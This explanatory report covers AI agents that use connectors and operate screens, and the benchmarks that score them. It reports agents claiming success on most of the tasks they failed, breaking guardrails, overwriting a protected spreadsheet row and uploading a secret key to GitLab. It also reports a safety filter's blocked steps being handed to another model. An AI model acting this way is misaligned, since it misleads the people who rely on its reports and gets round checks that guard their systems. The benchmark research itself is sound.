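Each method can find material that the other misses. An index can search several services at once and find passages by meaning as well as by exact words, and OpenAI credits indexing with faster responses and better quality. However, the index contains only what someone chose to copy. For instance, when a company connects Microsoft Teams to ChatGPT, an administrator selects which Teams content to include. A live connector can reach newer and more sensitive material, but only through the service's own search function. If that function matches only exact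 words, a search for "refund" will miss a message about "reimbursement", and the model may wrongly conclude that no such message exists.

OpenAI no longer offers indexing for individual Google accounts, so ChatGPT now queries a personal mailbox live. Companies can still index Google Drive. Neither of Microsoft's two types of connector writes back to the original system by default, so a company that wants Copilot to update records has to add a separate connector for actions.

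### Finding the booking and the boarding pass

Suppose the passenger gives an assistant permission to read Gmail. A search for the trip returns a booking confirmation from August, a schedule-change notice from 20 October, a check-in reminder, and an email with a boarding pass attached.

The confirmation email gives the booking reference and a scheduled arrival of 13:40. The October notice changes the arrival to 14:10. The plane landed at 18:10 on 12 November, so the delay is four and a half hours by the first email and four by the second. The airline announced the change more than fourteen days ahead, so under the approach in the reform's preamble, the delay is measured from the later time. The passenger is owed €400 either way, but a model that stopped at the first matching email would have put the wrong delay in the letter, and the airline could have disputed it.

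The boarding pass helps show that the passenger took the flight. But according to Cloud Wars in August, Claude's Gmail connector could access details about an attachment but not its contents, so Claude would be able to detect that a boarding pass was attached but not read the flight number or seat. The passenger could upload the file or save it to Google Drive, where Claude can read PDFs and images.

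Once the blanks are filled in, the assistant can leave the letter as a draft for the passenger to check, or send it if the passenger has granted permission to send email. ChatGPT can run a task when a new email arrives from a particular sender, so the passenger could have it compare the airline's reply with the claim. The mailbox token doesn't give access to the airline's system, so if the airline accepts claims only through its website, someone has to fill in the form on screen.

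### AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested models on office tasks across 47 simulated apps, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for linking such apps, and they based the tasks on workflows that its customers had found hard to set up.

In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, someone asks the model to mark the Meridian Corp deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database has three companies with similar names. One spreadsheet has an old exchange rate and a new one, which makes the €120,000 deal worth $156,000. Another spreadsheet lists Meridian as a mid-market account in December and an enterprise account in January. The rules for who gets the notice are in an email that the request doesn't mention. They require a second notice if the customer has a serious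 support case open, and that case is filed under Meridian's parent company.

A program then checks the final state of the apps. The right deal must be marked as won, and two teams must have received the correct figures. Three other teams must have received nothing, which stops a model from passing by emailing everyone. The model's closing message isn't graded, and the model fails the task if any check fails.

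The model has one tool that searches about 500 descriptions of app functions and another that sends requests to those functions. It can take up to 50 steps and can't ask questions. The benchmark has no logins or access tokens, so it measures what a model does once it has access. Every task requires at least one change to the data, so a chat-only model would score zero.

In April 2026 no model reached 10 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.6 and GPT-5.4 7.6. The scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans had deliberately made the tasks harder wherever models found them easy, by adding irrelevant records, misleading names and rules that override the obvious choice.

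Two of the researchers' checks help to show that the models could carry out the steps but mostly lacked a reliable way to find out which steps a task required. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 1.5 per cent on the benchmark, got 97 per cent on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. When the researchers supplied hints about which functions to call, but not the values to put in them, small models scored around 80 to 100 per cent on the regular tasks.

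Having to choose among hundreds of functions caused only some of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6 to 12.8 per cent with Zapier's own, simpler functions, and to 14.3 per cent when it received only the functions that each task needed. Models also gave up when an obvious search found nothing, looked in the customer database for facts that were in a spreadsheet, or handled only some of a dozen emails and reported that they had finished.

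Opus 4.7 reported success on 72 per cent of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 on 84 per cent and Gemini on 91 per cent. Office work has no equivalent of the compiler that let models check their proofs in AutoformBench, so a model has to check its work by inspecting the records itself.

Models with similar totals also had different strengths. Opus and Gemini scored within a point of each other, but Gemini failed 71 per cent of the tasks that Opus solved. Between them, they solved about 17 per cent of the benchmark. Some of the difference between the tasks they solved could be chance, since a model that barely manages a task may fail it on another run.

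Scores rose quickly over the following months. The later results below come from launch material by OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Tasks completed in full (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9 |

Two models produced the score reported for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's safety filter blocked steps in about 40 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 carried out those steps instead.

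These figures count only tasks finished in full, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 per cent leaves out any work it did on tasks it didn't finish. The research company Artificial Analysis runs the same 657 private tasks but gives partial credit, as described in its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Its scoring separates objectives, which the model has to achieve, from guardrails, which the model must not break. Carbon meets 94 per cent of the objectives on the company's *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard.

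Rough arithmetic shows how both numbers can be true. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 met 13.5 objectives for each guardrail it broke and broke 0.55 guardrails per task, so it met about 7.4 objectives per task. Claude Fable 5, which had almost the same overall score, met 73 per cent of its objectives. If Opus 4.8 met a similar share, an average task has about ten objectives. A model that met each of ten objectives 94 per cent of the time, independently, would finish 0.94¹⁰, or 54 per cent, of its tasks. The close match with 53.9 per cent is partly luck, because the calculation ignores broken guardrails, which also fail a task, and a model's misses tend to cluster. Still, a company that buys such a model should expect it to meet nearly every objective but leave almost half its tasks needing correction.

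The guardrails matter more once a model can write to real records. All the models that Artificial Analysis tested in July broke some, from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Google's small Gemma 3 models are among those with no violations on the current leaderboard, probably because they made very few changes.

Progress has been uneven across departments. In July, models did worst in finance, where they met about a third of the objectives, compared with about 60 per cent in support and operations. On Zapier's current leaderboard, the best model completes 65 per cent of finance tasks in full, while the best results are 46 per cent in support and 43 per cent in human resources.

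The benchmark is a poor forecast of results in a real office. Language models helped write the tasks, and the researchers could check only a sample by hand. The grader looks for exact text, so a sensible paraphrase of a required phrase fails. A new employee with the Meridian request could also ask a colleague where the routing policy is.

### Tasks written by professionals

Agents also score low on tasks written by people. *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses long assignments created by investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, which require an agent to work across several applications and their files. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of eight agents, at 24.0 per cent on the first attempt. That result predates all the models in the table above, so it is better evidence of how difficult the work is than of how well current systems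 perform.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (October 2026) focuses on customer records. Its tasks cover nine areas of business and draw on five customer-management applications that practitioners helped develop and review. Each task specifies which changes the agent should make and which it must not make. The simulated tools can also reject a request for business reasons, as a real system might block a refund above a clerk's limit.

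Some of its tasks test whether the agent refuses a request that company policy forbids. AutomationBench can't test this in the same way, because all of its tasks require a change. An agent that always acts could score well on it and still be unsafe to use with a company's customer database.

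## How a model operates a screen, mouse and keyboard

To fill in the claim form on the airline's website, a model needs computer use.

### The screenshot-action cycle

Computer use is the agent loop with screenshots as the tool results. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the context window. The model, which has to accept images as well as text, generates a tool call, such as a click at a certain point or text to type. The harness performs the action on a real or virtual computer, takes another screenshot and runs the model again.

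Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, gives Claude 17 actions. One of them, `zoom`, returns part of the screen at full resolution. A request to click looks like this (simplified):

```json
{"name": "left_click", "input": {"coordinate": [640, 300]}}
```

The two numbers are distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. If the harness shrank a 1920 × 1080 screen to 1280 × 720 before sending it, it has to multiply both numbers by 1.5 and click at (960, 450). A harness that skips this step always clicks too far up and to the left, even when the model has chosen the right point. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), mismatches between the image and the coordinates are the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

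Claude can also return several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing into it and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails, since later actions usually depend on earlier ones. Returning actions together saves time, but the model doesn't see the screen between them. If a click lands on the wrong field without causing an error, the text goes there too.

### Filing the claim on the airline's website

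Suppose the harness has opened a fictional airline's claim form in a browser. The model already has the booking reference, the flight number (XY1234), the flight date (12 November 2026), the length of the delay (four hours) and the amount due (€400).

1. The first screenshot shows an empty form. The model clicks the booking reference field and types the reference, then does the same for the flight number. A new screenshot shows both fields filled in.
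2. The model clicks the date field. A calendar opens at December, the current month, so the model clicks the arrow for the previous month and then the 12th.
3. The model clicks the next field, and the calendar closes. The new screenshot shows that the date field is still empty. The calendar had an "Apply" button, which the model didn't click.
4. The model reopens the calendar, selects 12 November again and clicks "Apply". This time the date appears in the field.
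5. The model enters the delay and the amount, and asks the passenger to approve the claim. It then clicks "Submit", and the page displays a case number.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 short tasks, each built around one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider, and sorted 8,864 failed attempts by cause. The largest group, 20.2 per cent, mostly involved sliders and similar controls that the model found but couldn't set to the right value. In another 19.9 per cent, the model lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a selection, before the change took effect. In 11.6 per cent, it left out a final step such as clicking "Apply" or "Save".

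The model recovered in step 4 because it checked the new screenshot against what it had expected. Models often fail to recover. Of the failed attempts that Guan and colleagues examined, 55.8 per cent ended with the model repeating an action. A wrong entry can also be harder to notice than an empty field. If the model had picked 12 December, the form might have accepted it.

### Reaching software that has no API

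The model could call `get_flight_arrival` only because a developer had written that function and the flight service offered an API. Many programs have no API, or none that outsiders can use. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that operating the screen is the only workable way to use these programs. The same clicks and keystrokes work on a claim form, a photo editor or a company's old stock-control program, and nobody has to describe each program's functions to the model in advance.

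Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, published when the company first released computer use, explained that developers had until then made tools to fit the model, but the model could now fit the tools people already use. The post also said that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, rather than increasing those skills. That is largely true of the claim form, where a chat-only model would know what belongs in every field.

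A suitable function, if one exists, is usually a better choice than computer use. One call can set a date exactly, while using the calendar took several clicks and a second attempt. Computer use is also limited to what the signed-in user can see and do. The passenger's assistant can't approve the claim, because only the airline's staff have the screen for doing so.

### Grounding and ScreenSpot-Pro

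Once the model has decided what to click, such as an "Apply" button, it has to find the target's exact location on the screen. Researchers call this grounding.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests this one skill with 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. Most of the screenshots come from professional programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. People with at least five years' experience of the program captured them, mostly during their normal work, and drew a box around each target. The model receives the screenshot and an instruction such as "delete file or folder", and its answer counts as correct if it falls inside the box. The average target covers 0.07 per cent of the image, equivalent to a square about 25 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 screenshot.

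The best model at launch, OS-Atlas-7B, was right 18.9 per cent of the time. It found 28.1 per cent of the targets with text labels but only 4.0 per cent of the icons without them. Li and colleagues suggest that icons from professional software are rare in the web data used to train models. The size of the images also caused much of the difficulty. When the researchers cropped the image to the area around the model's first guess and had it try again, its score rose to 40.2 per cent.

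GPT-4o scored just 0.8 per cent by itself because it could rarely locate a button precisely, but it could predict roughly where one would be from how programs usually arrange them. Li and colleagues had it suggest which part of the screen to search, for instance because a "new" button is often near a "delete" button, while OS-Atlas-7B supplied the coordinates. Together the two models scored 48.1 per cent.

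Newer models have largely closed this gap. In September 2026, OpenAI reported ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 76.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These runs used no tools, so the models presumably couldn't crop or enlarge the image.

A high score doesn't mean a model can complete a task. Each instruction has exactly one target, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can choose the next click or detect that a click had no effect. In the walkthrough, the model could easily have hit the "Apply" button, but it failed to identify that step as necessary.

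Small targets are still hard to click when the harness has to shrink screenshots of a large screen. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 display is about 5 pixels wide at 1280 × 720. Anthropic advises developers to let the model zoom in, or to have it use keyboard shortcuts instead of clicking.

### Screenshots, accessibility trees and program state

A screenshot isn't the only way for a model to perceive an interface. Operating systems and browsers also produce an accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen. Screen readers for blind people use it, and *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, can supply it with the screenshot or in place of it. For the claim form after step 3, part of the tree might read:

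```text
[14] textbox "Flight number"   value: "XY1234"
[15] textbox "Date of flight"  value: ""
[16] button  "Open calendar"
```

The empty date is explicit here, and the model can ask to click element 16 without estimating coordinates. On the web, a harness can also supply the page structure, or DOM, the browser's internal representation of the page. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes both kinds of structure as compact but often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with what appears on the screen. A screenshot shows how the screen looks but doesn't identify the elements on it.

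Guan and colleagues gave models the same tasks in four setups, all of which included a screenshot. With the screenshot alone, the model had to give coordinates. In two others, it referred to elements by number, using either marks drawn on the image or an accessibility tree. The fourth, a separate harness called Browser-Use, added page structure and a wider range of tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

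| Model | Screenshot only | Numbered marks | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |

The accessibility tree raised GPT-5 mini's score by 34 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better without it. Models that are poor at pointing benefit most from an alternative to it. Browser-Use scored highest, partly because it allowed up to four actions per turn, for a maximum of 80 per task compared with 20 in the other setups.

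Which setup works best also depends on how cluttered the page is and the type of action. On pages without clutter, GPT-5.4 completed 86.1 per cent of tasks from screenshots alone and 81.6 per cent with the tree. With moderate clutter, it completed 72.6 per cent from screenshots alone and 82.3 per cent with the tree. On tasks that involved dragging, the models averaged 57.4 per cent from screenshots and 29.7 per cent in Browser-Use, which couldn't properly reproduce a drag through the page structure.

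All of these models are now out of date. Guan and colleagues also ran the OpenAI models without the company's own computer-use interface, so the scores may understate what those models could do.

A picture or a tree may not show the program state, which is the data the software holds. In step 2 of the walkthrough, the calendar could show 12 November as selected while the stored date was still blank. Guan and colleagues graded the tasks by reading the stored values, which they hid from the models. An agent on its own machine can sometimes check the state directly, for example by opening a saved file from the terminal. The passenger's assistant can't query the airline's database, so its best evidence is the case number on the page.

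### From Claude's beta to the products of 2026

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls Sonnet the first frontier model to offer the ability in public beta. Willison (2024) explained the same day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, that the developer had to supply the computer. He thought the most important new feature was Claude's ability to give coordinates in a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models couldn't do reliably. He got Claude to search his website and install software, but it failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle.

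Anthropic trained Claude to count pixels so that it could place the cursor. The computer-use training covered only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Anthropic was surprised by how quickly Claude generalised from these to other software. Claude also corrected itself and tried again when something went wrong. The quick generalisation is plausible, since Claude had already learned from text what menus and dialogue boxes do. However, Anthropic's post gives no scores comparing programs used in training with unfamiliar ones.

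Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that Claude used only screenshots on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks that can also supply accessibility trees. Increasing the limit from 15 steps to 50 raised its score from 14.9 to 22 per cent. The first version was slow and had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. During one demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the screen recording and lost the footage. During another, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

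OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web agent first offered to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. OpenAI published success counts for a few sample tasks, each attempted ten times. Operator created a shopping list in a to-do app every time, but found a suitable house on a property site only three times.

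Detailed instructions made a large difference. Operator found a London concert hall with the right capacity, price and facilities eight times when the request included exact hours and a mention of the site's filters, and three times when it didn't. Operator succeeded four times with an unfamiliar HTML editor. OpenAI wrote that the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely used in training, which suggests that the generalisation Anthropic saw had limits. OpenAI chose these small samples as illustrations.

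ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, took over Operator's core functions, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI had noticed that many requests to Operator were better suited to Deep Research, so it combined the two. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's tools as a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal, direct API access and connectors. The agent could download a file, process it in the terminal and view the result in the visual browser, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Clicking on a screen was now one of several methods, for use when the others couldn't do the task.

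As of 2026, Anthropic has moved computer use out of beta on its own API. It recommends a separate browser tool, which reads the page itself, for tasks that stay within web pages. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software.

### Steps, minutes and misread screens

Computer use is slow because the model has to run again after every action or small group of actions. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two leading open-source agents at the time. In one case, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task that should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

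Taking screenshots and performing the actions took only 1 to 3 per cent of the agents' time. In one of the agents, Agent S2, planning the next step took 53 per cent and reviewing the last one took 34 per cent. Later steps were slower because the model had a longer history to process. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so about 110 to 200 screenshots would fill a context window of 200,000 tokens. A harness can delete old screenshots, but the model may then lose track of what it has already tried.

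Agents also take more steps than people. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of office software, they needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. Abhyankar and colleagues give a range of 2.7 to 4.3 for the best agents, but their measure also penalises long failed attempts. They found that agents could save a lot of time by grouping actions that can be carried out from a single screenshot. Spreadsheet tasks took an average of 13.2 separate actions but only 4.5 such groups.

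Misread screens can waste many more steps. When Abhyankar and colleagues asked the other agent, GTA1, to make Bing the default search engine, its planning model correctly decided to click the list of search engines. But the separate, smaller model that chose the coordinates kept pointing near the browser's tabs. The agent repeated this for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47, and eventually ran out of steps. Better grounding should make such loops less common, but it doesn't help when screenshots miss something. A notification can appear and vanish between two screenshots, and a screenshot of a web page may leave out a menu that the operating system draws on top.

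Giving a model an accessibility tree doesn't always save time. In Abhyankar and colleagues' tests, generating the tree took 3 to 26 seconds. Adding it cut the number of steps from 49 to 17 on one image-editing task, but raised the number from 21 to the limit of 50 on a word-processing task. They tried only one task per program, so these figures mainly show how much the effect can vary.

By 2026 agents were still much slower than people at using computers. In tests of small tasks by Guan and colleagues, people took an average of 4.8 seconds per task. The fastest combination of model and setup took 3.7 times as long, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. *OSExpert* (2026), which used more complex tasks, found that agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts.

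The newest models are much faster. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of that test, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and scored 65.7 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes and scored 72.6 per cent. OpenAI also updated the harness of its Codex agent. With the new harness, GPT-6 Astra completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of website use, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the earlier one.

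OpenAI says Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks faster than the user can, and illustrates this with timed demonstrations. But Anthropic warns in its guide that computer use may be too slow compared with a person, and recommends it for tasks where speed isn't critical, such as gathering information in the background or testing software.

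## What tests of computer use measure

Most published scores for computer use come from OSWorld, a benchmark released in April 2024 by XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. It has 369 tasks, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*. Each takes place on a real desktop in a virtual machine, with ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP.

In one task, the agent has to change the first two paragraphs of a document to double spacing. A script opens the document, and the agent works until it stops or runs out of steps. A program then checks only the final state of the computer, so the agent can use any method but gets no credit for merely claiming success.

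In XLANG Lab's original study, people completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best model at launch completed about 12 per cent. The table shows the scores of Anthropic's models since then. The 2024 scores are for the original benchmark, and the others come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results on a repaired version.

| Date | Model | Step limit | Tasks completed (%) |
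|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 14.9 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 22.0 |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 42.9 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 58.1 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9 |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0 |

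The step limit, or step budget, is the number of turns the harness allows before it ends the attempt. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 leads the older Sonnet 4 by 14 points when both have 50 steps, but with only 15 steps it does no better than Sonnet 4 with 50. A higher limit doesn't always help. Sonnet 4 scored 41.4 per cent with 100 steps, slightly less than with 50. Most entries on the leaderboard come from a single run, so a gap of two or three points may be due to chance.

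### The 2025 repair and the errors that remained

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release, but AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems. Some websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors, and some instructions could reasonably be read in more than one way. For example, the double-spacing task has a blank line between the two paragraphs. An agent could sensibly either double-space that line or leave it alone, so a checker that accepts only one of these would mark a correct answer wrong.

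According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months repairing OSWorld, and the repaired version came out in July 2025. They mostly changed the checkers, and rewrote instructions only where they had to, to keep scores roughly comparable with earlier ones. They also moved the tests to cloud computers because slow machines had been lowering scores. The human figure of 72 per cent comes from the original study, so people might score higher on the repaired version, which would make Fable 5's lead over them smaller than 14 points.

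Even the repaired benchmark marks some correct work as failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed the screenshots and actions from every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed. The benchmarks had wrongly failed 15.3 per cent of the 150 attempts.

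Of the 57 attempts from OSWorld-Verified, ten had wrong verdicts. In eight, the checker had rejected a valid solution. The other two involved broken tasks, one of which asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On the 104 shared cases, individual reviewers considered between 7.7 and 20.2 per cent of the verdicts wrong. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often benchmarks pass bad work.

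Errors of this kind lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Suppose 14 per cent of each model's recorded failures, the same rate as eight out of 57, are successes that the checker wrongly rejected. A model that scores 40 per cent should then have 48.4, and one that scores 80 should have 82.8, so the real gap is about 34 points instead of 40.

Small differences near the top of the table are hard to interpret. The research group Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10 per cent of OSWorld's tasks. Fable 5 failed 14 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, so another model's lead of one or two percentage points over it could depend on how each model happened to read a few faulty tasks.

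Epoch AI also questions how much of OSWorld tests computer use. About 15 per cent of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30 per cent an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Yutori's leaderboard therefore has a separate ranking for models that work without code, which Fable 5 leads. A system from the company Intelligence Indeed that can also run code has the highest overall score, 90.2 per cent.

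On short tasks, the best models now score close to the maximum even when they use only the screen. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) reported scores of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents lost points mostly by misreading values, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. When the top models used code tools instead of the browser, they scored two or three points higher at a half to a third of the cost.

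### OSWorld 2.0

The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They include filling in a visa application, rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing, and editing video.

One test of computer use runs on self-hosted versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so that a site can't change its layout or block an agent between runs. Each task starts in a workspace that already contains consistent files, messages and past records for one fictional person. The agent has to find much of the information it needs in that material because the request doesn't include it.

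The situation can also change while the agent works. In ten tasks, for instance, a new email or chat message may arrive that changes what the agent should do. Some tasks leave out information that only the user has. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user, working from a fixed set of facts, and answers only if the agent asks.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which test the final state of the files, websites and applications. Ordinary programs determine most of the score. The other 11.5 per cent comes from a language model, which judges things a program can't easily check, such as whether an email suits the situation.

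A small group of trained annotators produced about 90 per cent of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about long computer work in general than about any one profession.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests. It completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in full and received 54.8 per cent of the available credit, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 per cent, at about $25 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified.

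Length accounts for part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But agents also did badly on many short tasks. On 44 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, the models averaged less than 30 per cent of the credit. On one hotel-booking page, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent misses the close button because it clicks where the button was when it took the screenshot.

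### Failures on an expense claim

One OSWorld 2.0 task begins with a simple request to submit a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to do roughly the following:

1. Read the company's guidelines, which say which account codes to use and which documents to upload.
2. Find the receipts and tickets in Gmail, and match them to charges in the bank account.
3. Get the employee's details from an earlier expense report, because the request doesn't include them.
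4. Revise the claim if a new email arrives that changes it.
5. Ask the user about any evidence that is missing or doesn't agree.
6. Check the completed form and submit it.

No single step in the expense claim is especially difficult for a model that can read a screen and click accurately. Agents read the account-code rules, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the claim, but it could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence across many screens, but got some details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong in the claim it submitted.

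Yuan and colleagues attribute such losses partly to where agents keep their working information. An agent that records a receipt's amount only in its own reasoning may no longer have the exact figure hundreds of steps later, especially if it has condensed that reasoning to save space. A person might keep a list of amounts beside the form. Agents also rarely went back to fix mistakes, with error recovery and repair taking up less than 7 per cent of the activity of every model the researchers analysed.

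In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers while the agent was working, and agents often kept following the old rules. In the visa task, weaker models submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing financial documents.

OSWorld 2.0 doesn't measure screen skills alone either, although it was meant to focus on operating the interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, APIs and direct file edits. In the purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between code and the screen. In the same task, it kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one manager's approval.

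The checkpoints may also miss harm an agent does during a task. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab, along with a secret access key that somebody had left in a settings file. The researchers record side effects like this in separate safety reports, so two agents with equal scores may not be equally safe to use.

### Partial scores and finished tasks

The 20.6 per cent figure is binary completion, which Epoch AI defines as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The 54.8 per cent figure is the partial score, the average fraction of checkpoints passed per task, with some checkpoints weighted more than others.

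Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, each with 27 equally weighted checkpoints. It finishes two tasks and passes 12 checkpoints in each of the other eight:

partial score = (2 × 27 + 8 × 12) / (10 × 27) = 150 / 270 = 55.6 per cent

The agent's binary completion is 20 per cent. These results are close to those of Opus 4.8. If the agent had instead passed 24 checkpoints in every task, its partial score would be 88.9 per cent, but it would have completed no tasks.

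A published pair of scores also shows how far an agent got in the tasks it didn't finish. If b is the share of tasks finished and u is the average credit on the others, then

partial score = b + (1 − b) × u

For Opus 4.8, u = (0.548 − 0.206) / 0.794, or about 43 per cent, so its typical unfinished task needed more than one small correction. The checkpoints also aren't independent. If they were, an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 0.548 would finish about one task in eleven million.

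Mistaking a partial score for a binary completion rate can greatly exaggerate what an agent can do. In August 2026, Simular's agent, Sai, received a partial score of 73 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, but its binary completion was 28.25 per cent, according to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) took the partial score to mean that Sai could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

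The two measures can also rank models differently. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had a partial score of 66.9 per cent, lower than Sai's, but finished 32.0 per cent of tasks, more than Sai did. A user who will check and complete the work may care more about partial progress. Binary completion is more useful for an expense claim that the finance department will reject over one wrong field, since someone still has to find the error.

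*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent achieved each one. This is meant to show where attempts go wrong, since an agent that clicks in the wrong place needs a different fix from one that types the wrong text. More detailed scoring doesn't necessarily produce higher scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4 on OSWorld.

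### Versions, settings and step budgets

By late 2026 several versions of OSWorld 2.0 were in use. XLANG Lab and its partners changed tasks and grading between the June and August releases. Some companies report only the offline subset, presumably the tasks that don't need the live internet. Anthropic's latest results are for version 2.1.

| Version | Model | Partial score (%) | Binary completion (%) |
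|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, June release | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| 2.0, August release, modified by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 |
| 2.0, August release, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | not given |
| 2.1, offline set | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5 | not given |
| 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5 | not given |
| 2.1, offline set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2 | not given |
| 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3 | not given |

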